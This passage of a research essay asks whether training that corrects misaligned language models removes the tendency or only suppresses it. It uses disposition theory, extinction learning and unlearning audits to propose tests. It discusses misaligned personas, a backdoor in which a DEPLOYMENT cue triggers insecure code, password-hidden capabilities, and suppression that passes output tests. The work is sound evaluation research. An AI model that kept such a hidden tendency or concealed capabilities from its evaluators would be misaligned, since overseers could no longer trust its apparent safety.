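Attempts to keep the persona inactive during training can also fail. Nadaf cites one study in which a penalty on features linked to misalignment worked at first, but the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. In another, researchers pushed a model's activity away from the persona during bad training, and 51% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 24% without the push. The researchers think the optimizer compensated for the push.

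### What it would mean for the tendency to be absent

If other models resemble this one, a control network that never received bad training contains a misaligned persona too. Finding such a persona in a corrected model would therefore be evidence of suppression only if bad training had made the persona easier to activate, or active in more situations, and the correction had not fully reversed this.

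The persona is better understood as part of a capability than as a tendency, because writing a villain's dialogue also requires it. The tendency lies in the connections that activate the persona when nobody has asked for it. Corrective training could remove those connections without changing the persona, which would be enough for most purposes.

The persona may not come from human text. Nadaf examined only one model, which had already been trained as an assistant, and the persona directions overlap considerably with the direction that represents the assistant character. Instruction training may have sharpened the contrast between good and bad assistants or even created it. However, Nadaf cites other work that traces similar directions back to pretraining. This would be expected, because human text has many careless and malicious authors, and a model can predict their next words better if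 it represents what kind of author is writing.

Any model trained on ordinary human text therefore probably has some misaligned personas. When developers say a misaligned tendency is absent, they can reasonably mean only that their model is no closer to it than a comparable model that never had the bad training. Even that comparable model may be quite close, since a few thousand examples of insecure code were enough to make such models broadly misaligned.

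## Can something have a tendency that its own structure keeps from showing?

A skeptic could accept that a corrected network still contains much of the old computation but deny that it still has the old tendency. Suppose someone proves that the network will never flatter anyone, whatever the input. It still computes the signal that used to cause the flattery, as the unit with the raised threshold did, but the signal never affects a reply. If no input can bring out the flattery, it is hard to say what the network is still disposed to do.

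Philosophers have long argued about a similar question for ordinary objects. They call properties such as fragility and solubility *dispositions*, meaning properties that concern what an object would do in certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object can have a disposition without ever displaying it. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The skeptic therefore needs more than evidence that the network has never shown the tendency, and the imagined proof provides more because it covers every input the network could receive. These philosophers wrote about glasses, wires and people, so applying their arguments to neural networks goes beyond what they claimed.

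### Finks and masks

Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted the *simple conditional analysis*, which says that an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if someone struck it. On this analysis the skeptic is right, because no stimulus would make the corrected network flatter anyone.

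In 1994, C. B. Martin published a counterexample in which a machine monitors a live wire and makes it dead the moment a conductor touches it. Until then the wire is live, even though it would not conduct electricity if a conductor touched it. Such a machine is a *fink*, something that removes a disposition in just the conditions that would trigger it. David Lewis notes in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that an ordinary fast circuit breaker is a fink if the disposition is to deliver a current for long enough to kill someone.

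A *mask* leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998), who calls masks antidotes, discussed cases such as a fragile glass in packing material. The packing would keep the glass from breaking if someone struck it, but it does not make the glass itself any tougher. Handfield and Bird (2008), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, compare finks and masks using a household fire that would burn the building down if it got too hot. A sprinkler set off by the heat is a fink, because it puts the fire out. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace when it gets too hot are a mask, because the fire burns as fiercely as before but cannot spread.

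Suppression in a network usually resembles a mask, which keeps a tendency from showing without removing it. GPT-2, for example, kept its swear-word vectors when training made it less toxic. A fink would destroy the circuit behind a tendency whenever an input triggered it. This can't happen while a network's weights stay the same as it processes an input, but it could happen in a model that kept learning while people used it.

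An object can also seem to have a disposition that it lacks. Lewis imagines someone who hates styrofoam and tears a styrofoam dish apart when he hears something strike it. The dish would end up broken after being struck, but few people would call it fragile. Experiments that push a network toward an old behavior could similarly suggest a tendency that the network lacks, because the push itself may produce the behavior. This may have happened when amplifying bird features made an image classifier recognize birds.

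In Lewis's own analysis, an object has a disposition if something inside it, such as the molecular structure of the glass, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response if the object kept that property for long enough. This solves the problem of finks, since the wire would conduct electricity if it stayed as it was when something touched it. It does not solve the problem of masks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the glass in its packing keeps its structure and still does not break. The corrected network likewise keeps its weights and still does not flatter, so Lewis's analysis does not refute the skeptic.

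In cases of masking, Lewis preferred to specify the stimulus more carefully. A poison, for example, is disposed to kill people who swallow it without an antidote. One could similarly say that the corrected network is disposed to flatter when a message invites flattery and the threshold is back at its old value. Lewis suspected that the choice between describing such cases this way and calling them masks might be "only a difference between styles of book-keeping".

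### When the obstacle is part of the object

In the standard examples, the obstacle lies outside the object. Lewis describes a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to toughen it with a spell if anything strikes it. The glass is identical to others from the same production line. Lewis holds that identical objects under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so this glass is as fragile as the others. The same reasoning applies if a company runs two copies of a chatbot and puts one behind a separate program that blocks flattering replies. Both copies have the same weights, so by Lewis's principle they have the same tendencies, even though customers see flattery from only one.

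Corrective training puts the obstacle in the network's weights, so every exact copy has it too, and there is no unblocked duplicate to compare against. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can have a disposition when the fink or mask that keeps it from showing is *intrinsic*, meaning part of the object's own makeup.

Handfield and Bird argue that something cannot have a tendency that its own structure keeps from showing, at least if the obstacle is lasting. Suppose the sorcerer enchants the glass itself, so that a blow would cause it to lose its breakable structure. They find it plausible that this glass is not fragile. Their most persuasive example compares two people who drink milk. Joon's body does not make lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, so Joon adds some to the drink. Joon is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks the intolerance. Jim's body makes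 lactase naturally, and we would not say that he is also lactose intolerant but has a built-in antidote.

This example applies best to a model that never misbehaved. Such a model may represent insults and also have connections that keep them out of its replies, but calling it a toxic model with a built-in antidote would be as odd as calling Jim lactose intolerant. A corrected network is more like the enchanted glass, because it misbehaved until training added the obstacle. Handfield and Bird say that the glass lost its fragility by gaining a property, while its molecular structure stayed the same. Their view therefore allows a distinction between suppression and removal. It implies only that a network with a suppressed tendency does not, strictly speaking, have that tendency.

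Randolph Clarke (2008) argues instead that something can have a tendency that its own structure keeps from showing. In an example that Kittle (2015) discusses in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, a strong man acquires an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Until he touches one, his muscles are unchanged, and Clarke considers him still strong. A network is in much the same position if training has corrected its behavior but left the circuit for the old behavior intact.

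Sungho Choi replies that Clarke's reasoning would justify absurd conclusions. It would imply that aluminum is disposed to rust, because aluminum has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust, even though a layer of oxide forms on its surface and protects it. It would also imply that a flying bird is disposed to fall out of the sky, because the bird is heavy enough to fall.

Choi's objection matters for language models because of cases like Nadaf's, in which a well-behaved model already contained a misaligned persona. If having the machinery for a tendency were enough to have the tendency, this model would have had a misaligned tendency before anyone trained it on bad advice. Anyone who says that a corrected network still has its old tendency needs to explain why nearly every capable model doesn't have that tendency too.

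### Can someone take the obstacle away without adding anything?

In *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, Tugby (2016) proposes a way to tell such cases apart. A robot might carry enough charge to kill anyone who touches it, but also contain a device that disconnects the battery at the first touch. Lauren Ashwell (2010) had raised a worry that applies here: if the robot is not disposed to electrocute people, why does it need the device? An opponent can answer that the robot would become disposed to do so if someone removed the device.

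Tugby replies that taking the device out gives the robot nothing except the lack of a device. A mere lack cannot create a power to kill, so the robot must have had the disposition all along. More generally, an object has a disposition despite an internal obstacle if it meets two conditions:

- It has a part that people would ordinarily think gives it the disposition.
- Someone could remove the obstacle without otherwise adding anything to the object.

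Aluminum does not meet the condition about removal, because stopping it from forming its protective layer would mean turning it into a different material, such as an alloy. Tugby accepts that the bird is disposed to fall, since it has to work constantly to stay in the air.

The claim that a lack cannot create a disposition is doubtful. Removing a pillar from a bridge adds nothing to the bridge, yet most people would say that the removal made the bridge liable to collapse. Tugby could say, as with the bird, that the bridge was disposed to collapse from the start, but then nearly everything that depends on a support would be disposed to fall.

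Some networks pass Tugby's test easily. Jain and colleagues restored an old counting ability just by deleting a few neurons, which is as clearly a removal as taking out the robot's device. The test is much harder to apply to the less toxic GPT-2, because training slightly shifted a very large number of its weights. Undoing those shifts would mean replacing one set of numbers with another, and nothing determines whether changing a weight from 0.31 to 0.30 removes or adds something.

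Tugby also warns against confusing a blocked disposition with one that an object lacks but could acquire. Tugby borrows an example from Sydney Shoemaker: a knife-shaped piece of butter could cut wood if it were steel, but it has no hidden power to do so. Similarly, any capable network could learn to flatter with enough training, but that doesn't mean it already has a hidden tendency to flatter. Suppression lies somewhere between the cases of the robot and the butter, depending on how much training would have to add to produce the behavior.

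Michael Fara suggests judging instead by how long the obstacle lasts. Suppose someone gets a stomachache from lemons unless they drink milk first. Fara says that just after drinking the milk, this person is still disposed to get a stomachache from lemons, but that an operation with the same effect would remove the disposition. If "lasting" means that the obstacle will in fact remain for a long time, then two identical networks could have different tendencies today because one developer plans to fine-tune next week and the other doesn't. That conflicts with Lewis's principle that identical objects have the same dispositions.

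### Tendencies that come in degrees

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) raise further problems for analyses of this kind. One is the Achilles' heel, illustrated by a tough block that is not fragile even though a blow to one exact spot would shatter it. Another is that dispositions come in degrees, since one glass can be more fragile than another. They propose that an object is disposed to behave in a certain way in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. Context determines which proportion is suitable, and a larger proportion means a stronger disposition.

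This is close to how researchers already measure tendencies in language models. If a model misbehaves with probability p(x) on input x, the strength of its tendency could be

strength = Σ w(x) · p(x)

where w(x) is the importance of each input and all the values of w(x) add up to 1. A model that misbehaves only on one strange string of characters then has an Achilles' heel, not a strong tendency.

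The result depends heavily on the choice of w. Take the GPT-4o model that gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in a code-like format and almost never on ordinary questions. If the ordinary rate were zero and 1% of conversations used the format, the overall rate would be about 0.2%. If half of them used it, as they might in a coding tool, the rate would be about 11%, even though the model's weights would be the same.

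The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has a clear way to compare proportions of infinitely many cases, or to decide how much each case should count. The first problem largely disappears for language models. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a finite number of possible 1,000-token inputs, 10^5000. The weighting problem remains, because nearly all of these inputs are gibberish.

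Kittle argues that a disposition isn't fully defined until one specifies the circumstances. A metal rod may be disposed to break when someone drops it in a laboratory at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, but not in a kitchen, and both are true of the rod wherever it is. A bird, likewise, is disposed to fall in a vacuum. By the same reasoning, the claim that GPT-4o lost its misaligned tendency is incomplete until one says whether the claim covers code-like prompts.

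Kittle also explains how something can have opposite dispositions at once. A young football player might count as disposed to run the ball for a touchdown if he does so in 30% of relevant situations, and as disposed to drop it if he does so in 20%. A half-corrected model could likewise tend both to flatter users and to be frank with them. But if a bird must fly in 90% of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can also count as disposed to fall in the same circumstances only if falling in 10% of cases or fewer is enough.

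The cases that Manley and Wasserman count vary an object's surroundings, not its makeup. If a network would not flatter on any input, the proportion is zero, so on their view too it has no tendency to flatter. Vetter and Busse, in *Modal dispositionalism and necessary perfect masks*, consider a more extreme obstacle, one that makes it impossible for a disposition ever to show itself. They raise it as a problem for the theory that something is possible if and only if some object has a disposition for it. The obstacle in a corrected network could work on every input, but it would not make flattery impossible, because further training could change the weights that block it.

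### The whole network and its parts

The skeptic can be right that the whole network lacks a tendency, even if part of the network has it. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with a fail-safe that drops boron rods into the pile when radiation rises. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down, but the system of uranium, rods and fail-safe is not, as long as the fail-safe works. These claims do not conflict because they are about different objects. Similarly, the corrected network has no tendency to flatter if no input can make it flatter, but the circuit without the raised threshold does have that tendency.

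Handfield and Bird would ask why that part deserves special attention, a question they call the *privileging problem*. They illustrate it with a pocket calculator whose processor could add numbers of any length, but whose memory and display hold only ten digits. Anyone who says the calculator can really add any two numbers has to explain why the processor matters more than the processor and memory together. Parts also behave differently from wholes. For example, a circuit can't produce flattery on its own, because the rest of the network has to turn its signal into words.

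We can partly identify the basis of a tendency from a corrected network's history. It is the part that produced the behavior before training added the obstacle, provided that a network that never had the tendency lacks that part. This condition excludes the general knowledge of insults and villains that any capable model has. The method works less well if training changed that part and the obstacle together, because there may then be no clear line between them.

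*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability *latent* if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity) can bring it out, and *absent* if the model would need training to acquire it. Applied to tendencies, this definition would make blocked flattery latent if steering could push the signal past the raised threshold. But steering also produced misaligned answers in Nadaf's untouched model, so the definition would count as latent some tendencies that the model had never shown.

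If the weights stay fixed and the proof covers every input, saying that the whole network lacks the tendency leads to the same predictions about its replies as saying that a part has it. The surviving part matters if the weights change or the proof turns out not to cover some inputs. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) applies the language of dispositions directly to language models and argues that establishing that a model is aligned requires evidence that its dispositions stay stable under disturbances, unfamiliar conditions and changed incentives, as well as outputs that satisfy evaluators.

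## What tests would separate a suppressed tendency from an absent one?

Psychologists have faced a similar question about animals. If an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone to a rat just before a mild shock, the rat starts to freeze when it hears the tone. If the experimenter then keeps playing the tone without the shock, the freezing stops, which psychologists call *extinction*. The rat may have lost the association between tone and shock, or it may have kept the association and learned something that overrides it, and its behavior is the same in both cases.

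### How extinguished fears come back

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of learning in which extinction erases the association. Each cue that is present on a trial has a strength V, which changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the strength of the shock, which is zero during extinction, ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, and α and β set the speed of learning. If the tone is the only cue, its strength falls to zero and nothing is left of the association. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, psychologists now widely reject this prediction, because extinguished responses can return in several ways:

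- In *spontaneous recovery*, the response returns after some time has passed.
- In *renewal*, it returns when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the association.
- In *reinstatement*, it returns after the animal receives the shock alone, without the tone.
- In *rapid reacquisition*, the animal relearns the association faster than it first learned it.

On the account that the psychologist Mark Bouton gave in 2004, extinction adds a second memory that competes with the first.

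The failed prediction is relevant to neural networks because the Rescorla–Wagner rule is equivalent to the delta rule, which is gradient descent for a single unit that adds up its inputs (Qiao, 2025, *Attention as Conditioning*). Even this rule does not erase everything when several cues are present. Suppose the tone has a strength of 1 and extinction takes place in a new room with nine features, which start at 0 and change as fast as the tone does. Each trial lowers all ten strengths equally, and learning stops when they add up to zero. The tone is then at 0.9 and each feature of the room is at −0.1. In any other room, the tone would still produce 90% of the old response. The room's features act like the suppressors in the earlier worked example. This could explain renewal, but not why a response returns with time alone.

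Experimenters use these returns as tests. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* describes renewal as a way to tell a damaged memory from an extinguished one, since a change of context can bring back only the extinguished one. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, four groups of mice learned to fear a tone and went through different extinction procedures a month later. All four then had more extinction training, and by the end they froze equally little. The researchers then tested for spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement. One group showed none of the three; it had spent five minutes in an unfamiliar arena two hours before a procedure that combined a reminder of the tone with extinction.

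The researchers took this result as a sign that the extinction memory had persisted, not that the fear memory was gone. Very durable suppression could also pass all three tests.

### Which of these happen in networks

An ordinary network cannot show spontaneous recovery, because its weights change only during training. Networks in which part of the correction fades, such as Hinton and Plaut's network with fast weights, are an exception. Qiao looked for spontaneous recovery in linear transformers, language-model architectures that store associations in a running memory as they process input. For several simple versions, Qiao proved that an extinguished association cannot recover by itself if later input is unrelated to it. Trained models showed no recovery either. But these associations form while a model processes input, so the results do not directly concern what training does to weights.

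The other ways that an extinguished response returns have closer counterparts in neural networks. Cues from the bad training data revived misbehavior in GPT-4o, much as returning to the room where a fear was learned revives the fear. General facts about Harry Potter brought back passages that a model had unlearned, which loosely resembles reinstatement. Rapid reacquisition corresponds to savings. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reports it in a simulated brain circuit that relearned an extinguished association faster than it had first learned it. But in Qiao's experiments, models that used the delta rule showed no savings, because the rule had erased the trace of the original learning.

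A test on a network can change the input, as renewal does, or the weights, as relearning does. It can also compare the network with one that never had the tendency. Each approach leads to a different definition of "absent".

### The same as a retrained network

The strictest definition is the standard for unlearning described earlier, which compares two procedures: correcting a network, and retraining it from scratch without the offending data. Let U be the network that results from training and then correction, and R the network that results from retraining without the data. The two are *(ε, δ)-indistinguishable* if, for every set S of possible networks,

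Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are equally likely to produce any given network. If only δ is zero, someone examining a single network that is equally likely to have been corrected or retrained can guess correctly which it was at most 52.5% of the time when ε is 0.1, but might be right 95% of the time when ε is 3.

The definition covers every possible test, since the networks that pass a given test form a set S. For example, a procedure that met the definition with tiny ε and δ would leave no detectable savings. Meeting it that closely is very hard. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a competition between unlearning methods, notes that the only known way to make the match exact for models like neural networks is to retrain at least part of the model from scratch.

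Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, developed a way to detect incomplete unlearning. They train a network many times, each time on a random half of some candidate batches of data, and then make it unlearn those batches. An auditor examines the result and guesses which batches the network had trained on. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be no better than chance, so guesses that beat chance put a lower bound on ε. This bound was very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee. For common methods without one, including gradient ascent, it was often above 50. At that level the definition guarantees practically nothing, since e^50 is about 5 × 10^21. An audit can therefore refute a claim of removal, but a small bound does not prove the claim.

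The definition has to concern procedures because we can't tell from a network's weights alone how it was trained. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce practically the same weights. This is a serious problem for a company that has to prove it deleted someone's data, but less of a problem for tendencies, because networks with the same weights behave the same way whatever they were trained on.

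The main objection to this definition is that the retrained network is rarely available, because retraining a large language model is extremely expensive and a tendency may have no identifiable data to leave out. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to forget harmful behavior expresses a policy. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether the model should withhold only step-by-step instructions for weapons or some general chemistry as well. The definition is much easier to apply to model organisms, because the researchers know which bad data they added.

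### Certifying removal without retraining

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested how much one can establish without a retrained network. They taught small language models invented facts, then made them unlearn half. To check their verdicts, they also trained networks without those facts. They studied 45 combinations of model and random seed.

Even the retrained networks were an imprecise standard. Repeating the retraining changed the probability of individual facts. For nine facts out of ten, the change was typically no more than a factor of 2.5, but it was much larger in the noisiest family of models. When Yang and Yeung set fixed pass marks for forgetting and for preserving other knowledge, the retrained network passed in only one of 45 cases. A test of removal therefore has to allow for the normal variation between retrained networks.

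The test also has to use new wording. Researchers commonly compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the facts, using the same phrasings as in training. Yang and Yeung found that even models which did well on this comparison assigned paraphrases of the unlearned facts about 17 times as much probability as if they had never learned them.

Of the methods that needed no retrained network, the most reliable compared the unlearned facts with similar invented facts the model had never seen. If a model favors the unlearned facts over the invented ones, it has kept some knowledge of them. In a final check, this test rejected all 45 models that had not unlearned anything and accepted 44 of the 45 retrained ones.

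Such a test needs enough facts for comparison. With m unlearned facts and n facts the model has never seen, the smallest p-value (the probability of so extreme a result by chance) that a ranking of them can give is

1 / C(m + n, m)

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m facts out of m + n. With four of each, the smallest p-value is 1/70. Yang and Yeung were testing up to 20 unlearned models at a time and needed about 1/400 to reject any of them, so four of each could never have been enough, however much a model remembered. Sixteen never-seen facts brought the minimum down to 1/4,845, and the test then rejected 498 of 820 models.

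Output tests of this kind are weak at detecting deliberate suppression. Yang and Yeung took models that still had the facts and subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the answer words before the output. In 12 of the 45 cases, the altered model passed every output test. They note that relearning or access to the model's internals could reveal the suppression. *Suppression or Deletion* likewise recommends that evaluations examine a network's internal mechanisms as well as its outputs.

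The method also fails when a model can infer the forgotten material from what it retains. On a public benchmark of invented authors, the answers share a style, so even a retrained network assigns much higher probability to the missing answers than to answers to entirely new questions. The test rejected every unlearned model on this benchmark. Yang and Yeung prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can reliably identify a good model without the retrained network unless the available measurements determine how much knowledge that network would have contained.

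Most tendencies probably don't meet this condition. A model trained without a particular set of flattering replies would still flatter people sometimes, because ordinary text contains flattery. Without training that model, developers have no good way to know how often.

### No input that brings it out

Developers could instead require that no input triggers the behavior. Let p(x) be the probability of the behavior on input x. The tendency is absent for a class of inputs X, up to a small tolerance τ, if

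max p(x) ≤ τ, over all x in X

The set of inputs X should exclude requests for a flattering speech, since a tendency is a disposition to do something unasked. Steering a model's internal activity should count as an input only if the same steering does not produce the behavior in a control network. Otherwise, even Nadaf's untouched model would count as misaligned.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to knowledge. It calls a capability concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and erased if none can. By this standard, the unlearning method RMU erases knowledge, though the paper notes that light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. In the data-filtering experiments described earlier, a model treated with RMU relearned the material much faster than a model that had never seen it, so RMU mostly suppresses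 knowledge when judged by relearning speed.

Nobody can test a model on every input. If it behaves well on N randomly chosen inputs, its average rate of misbehavior on inputs of that sort is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, or 1 in 100,000 for 300,000 clean answers. But its rate on particular inputs could still be much higher. A model that misbehaves every time it sees one particular sequence of three tokens would almost certainly pass, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 such sequences.

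A targeted search does better than random sampling but can still fail. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers built models with hidden capabilities that a password reveals, then tried to bring out those capabilities without the password. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the most resistant models. The researchers knew what they were looking for, but developers searching for an unknown cue usually don't.

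### The cost of bringing the behavior back

The remaining definition measures how much someone must add to a network to restore the behavior, and compares this with a control network:

recovery ratio = (cost for the corrected network) / (cost for the control network)

A ratio near 1 means that the corrected network is no closer to the behavior than the control. If the ratio compares numbers of training steps, savings are 1 minus the ratio. Researchers can also count examples, changed weights or bits of information.

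Counting how many weights must be trained to bring out a behavior can show how much of it was already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred 16-bit weights hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text, so most of what the model needed for these tasks must have been in the other weights.

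Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the cost in bits. A network that gives the right answer a probability P needs −log₂ P bits to encode it, so a surprising answer costs more. They add up this cost for each training example just before the network learns from it, then subtract what the final network would need for the same number of new examples:

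EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test

EDL stands for excess description length. ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, and θᵢ₋₁ is the network's weights just before that example. n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final network's average loss on new examples. If the answers are random, EDL is about zero, because memorizing them does not help the network answer new questions.

Suppose a corrected network and a control network both learn to flatter, and both end up needing 0.5 bits per reply. The corrected network needs 6.5, 3.5 and 1.5 bits for the first three replies and 0.5 from then on, so its EDL is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. The control network averages 2.5 bits per reply over the first 200 replies, so its EDL is 200 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 400 bits. The recovery ratio is 10/400 = 0.025, which would be strong evidence of suppression.

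*Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and sometimes takes only a single example. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a prerequisite skill in advance cut the information it needed for a task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This supports the idea that a small information requirement reflects what the network has already learned.

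Enough training can teach a network almost any behavior, so a behavior's return after retraining is weak evidence that it was only suppressed. The evidence is even weaker for tendencies, because they can take little training to teach. A capable model that never flatters anyone can still write flattery, so training only has to make it do so by default. Picking one of about 1,000 things a model can already do takes only 10 bits of information. A control network that never had the tendency may therefore need little more training to acquire it than the corrected network needs to regain it. Judged by the amount of training alone, both would seem to have a suppressed tendency. Researchers need the ratio of the two amounts, measured precisely enough to detect a modest difference.

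The measurement has other pitfalls:

- The result depends on the training method. Cheap recovery by any method shows that the behavior was close, but expensive recovery may only mean that nobody tried the right method.
- EDL is an average over inputs. If a tendency appears in only 1% of conversations, relearning it changes the average very little, so researchers should measure it within those conversations.
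- Networks quickly learn the format of an answer, which can look like a recovered behavior. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The choice of control also affects how to interpret a fast recovery. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used two kinds of control when they trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then abruptly switched to another, to imitate children who lose their first language after being adopted abroad. Networks that switched from German to French soon did about as badly on German as if they were hearing scrambled audio. Across the experiments, networks still relearned their lost language 14% faster than networks that had never heard it.

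Early practice with any similar language might have sped up learning just as much, so Plantinga and colleagues added a control that had started with a related language, such as English instead of German. The networks that had lost the language itself still learned it faster than the control did. Much or all of the advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a network that had no early exposure, so the surviving trace was mainly in the original early layers. A similar study of flattery could add a control that had learned a different bad habit, such as rudeness, and then had that trained away. If the formerly rude model learned to flatter as quickly as the formerly flattering one, the speed would not be evidence of leftover flattery.

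### Noticing an opportunity and acting on it

Training may remove one part of a tendency and leave another. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT. It has to detect the word and then respond to it:

P(insecure code) = P(detects the cue) · P(writes insecure code, given that it detects the cue)

A tendency that appears only in deployment depends on the model both detecting deployment and responding to it. Corrective training can nearly eliminate the behavior by reducing either one. If only the response is gone, the model may still detect deployment, and later training could connect that detection to some other behavior. Researchers could use a probe to test whether the detection remains, comparing the result with a control.

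Relearning can test the parts of the tendency separately. Researchers could train one copy of the corrected model to write insecure code in response to the old cue and another to do so in response to a new cue, then train two copies of a control model the same way. If the corrected model learns faster than the control with both cues, the response has probably survived. If it learns faster only with the old cue, the surviving part is more likely to be the detector for that cue or its connection to the response.

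### Three networks with equally good behavior

Imagine that a company accidentally trained a model on 5,000 flattering replies. It tries three methods of correction, which produce networks A, B and C. None of them flatters anyone in 10,000 ordinary test conversations. The company knows which data caused the problem, so it can also train control networks without it. It repeats each method 20 times with different random seeds and trains 20 controls. These are the typical results, all invented:

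| Test | A | B | C | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often a program can tell the network from a control by its ordinary replies (guessing gives 50%) | 52.5% | 50% | 95% | n/a |
| Highest rate of flattery on any kind of prompt in a broad search | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flattering examples needed before it flatters in half of ordinary conversations | 190 | 12 | 205 | 200 (range 170–230) |

In the search, Network A still flattered people when the prompt was laid out like a form. In ordinary conversations it is no closer to flattery than the controls are, so a relearning test limited to those conversations would have missed the tendency.

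In network B, the tendency is suppressed. Its ordinary replies look the same as a control's and no prompt brings out flattery, yet 12 examples are enough to restore it, a saving of 94%. Network B would fail the full (ε, δ) definition because relearning is one of the tests in that definition. The program missed the suppressed tendency because its only input was the network's replies.

Network C has lost the tendency, although it is easy to tell from a control. The company should find out how the two differ. If Network C's replies are just shorter, the difference has nothing to do with flattery.

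Calling the tendency absent is therefore justified if the network matches the controls both in the search and in the amount of training needed to produce the tendency, even if it differs from a retrained network in other ways. The claim covers only the prompts in the search and the training methods the company tried. Because the controls vary, with some needing only 170 examples, a head start of up to about 15% could also go unnoticed.

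The company can also estimate how much a match should reassure it. In an earlier invented example, suppression and removal were equally likely, which left about a 5% chance of misbehavior in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose that 90% of networks without the tendency would match the controls on recovery, but only 5% of networks with a suppressed tendency would. A match then multiplies the odds of removal by 18. The probability of suppression falls from 50% to about 5%, and that chance of misbehavior falls to about 0.6%.

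Without controls, the company could judge only whether relearning seemed slow. If half of the networks with a suppressed tendency also passed this looser test, a pass would multiply the odds that the tendency was absent by only 1.8, and the chance of misbehavior would still be about 3.6%.
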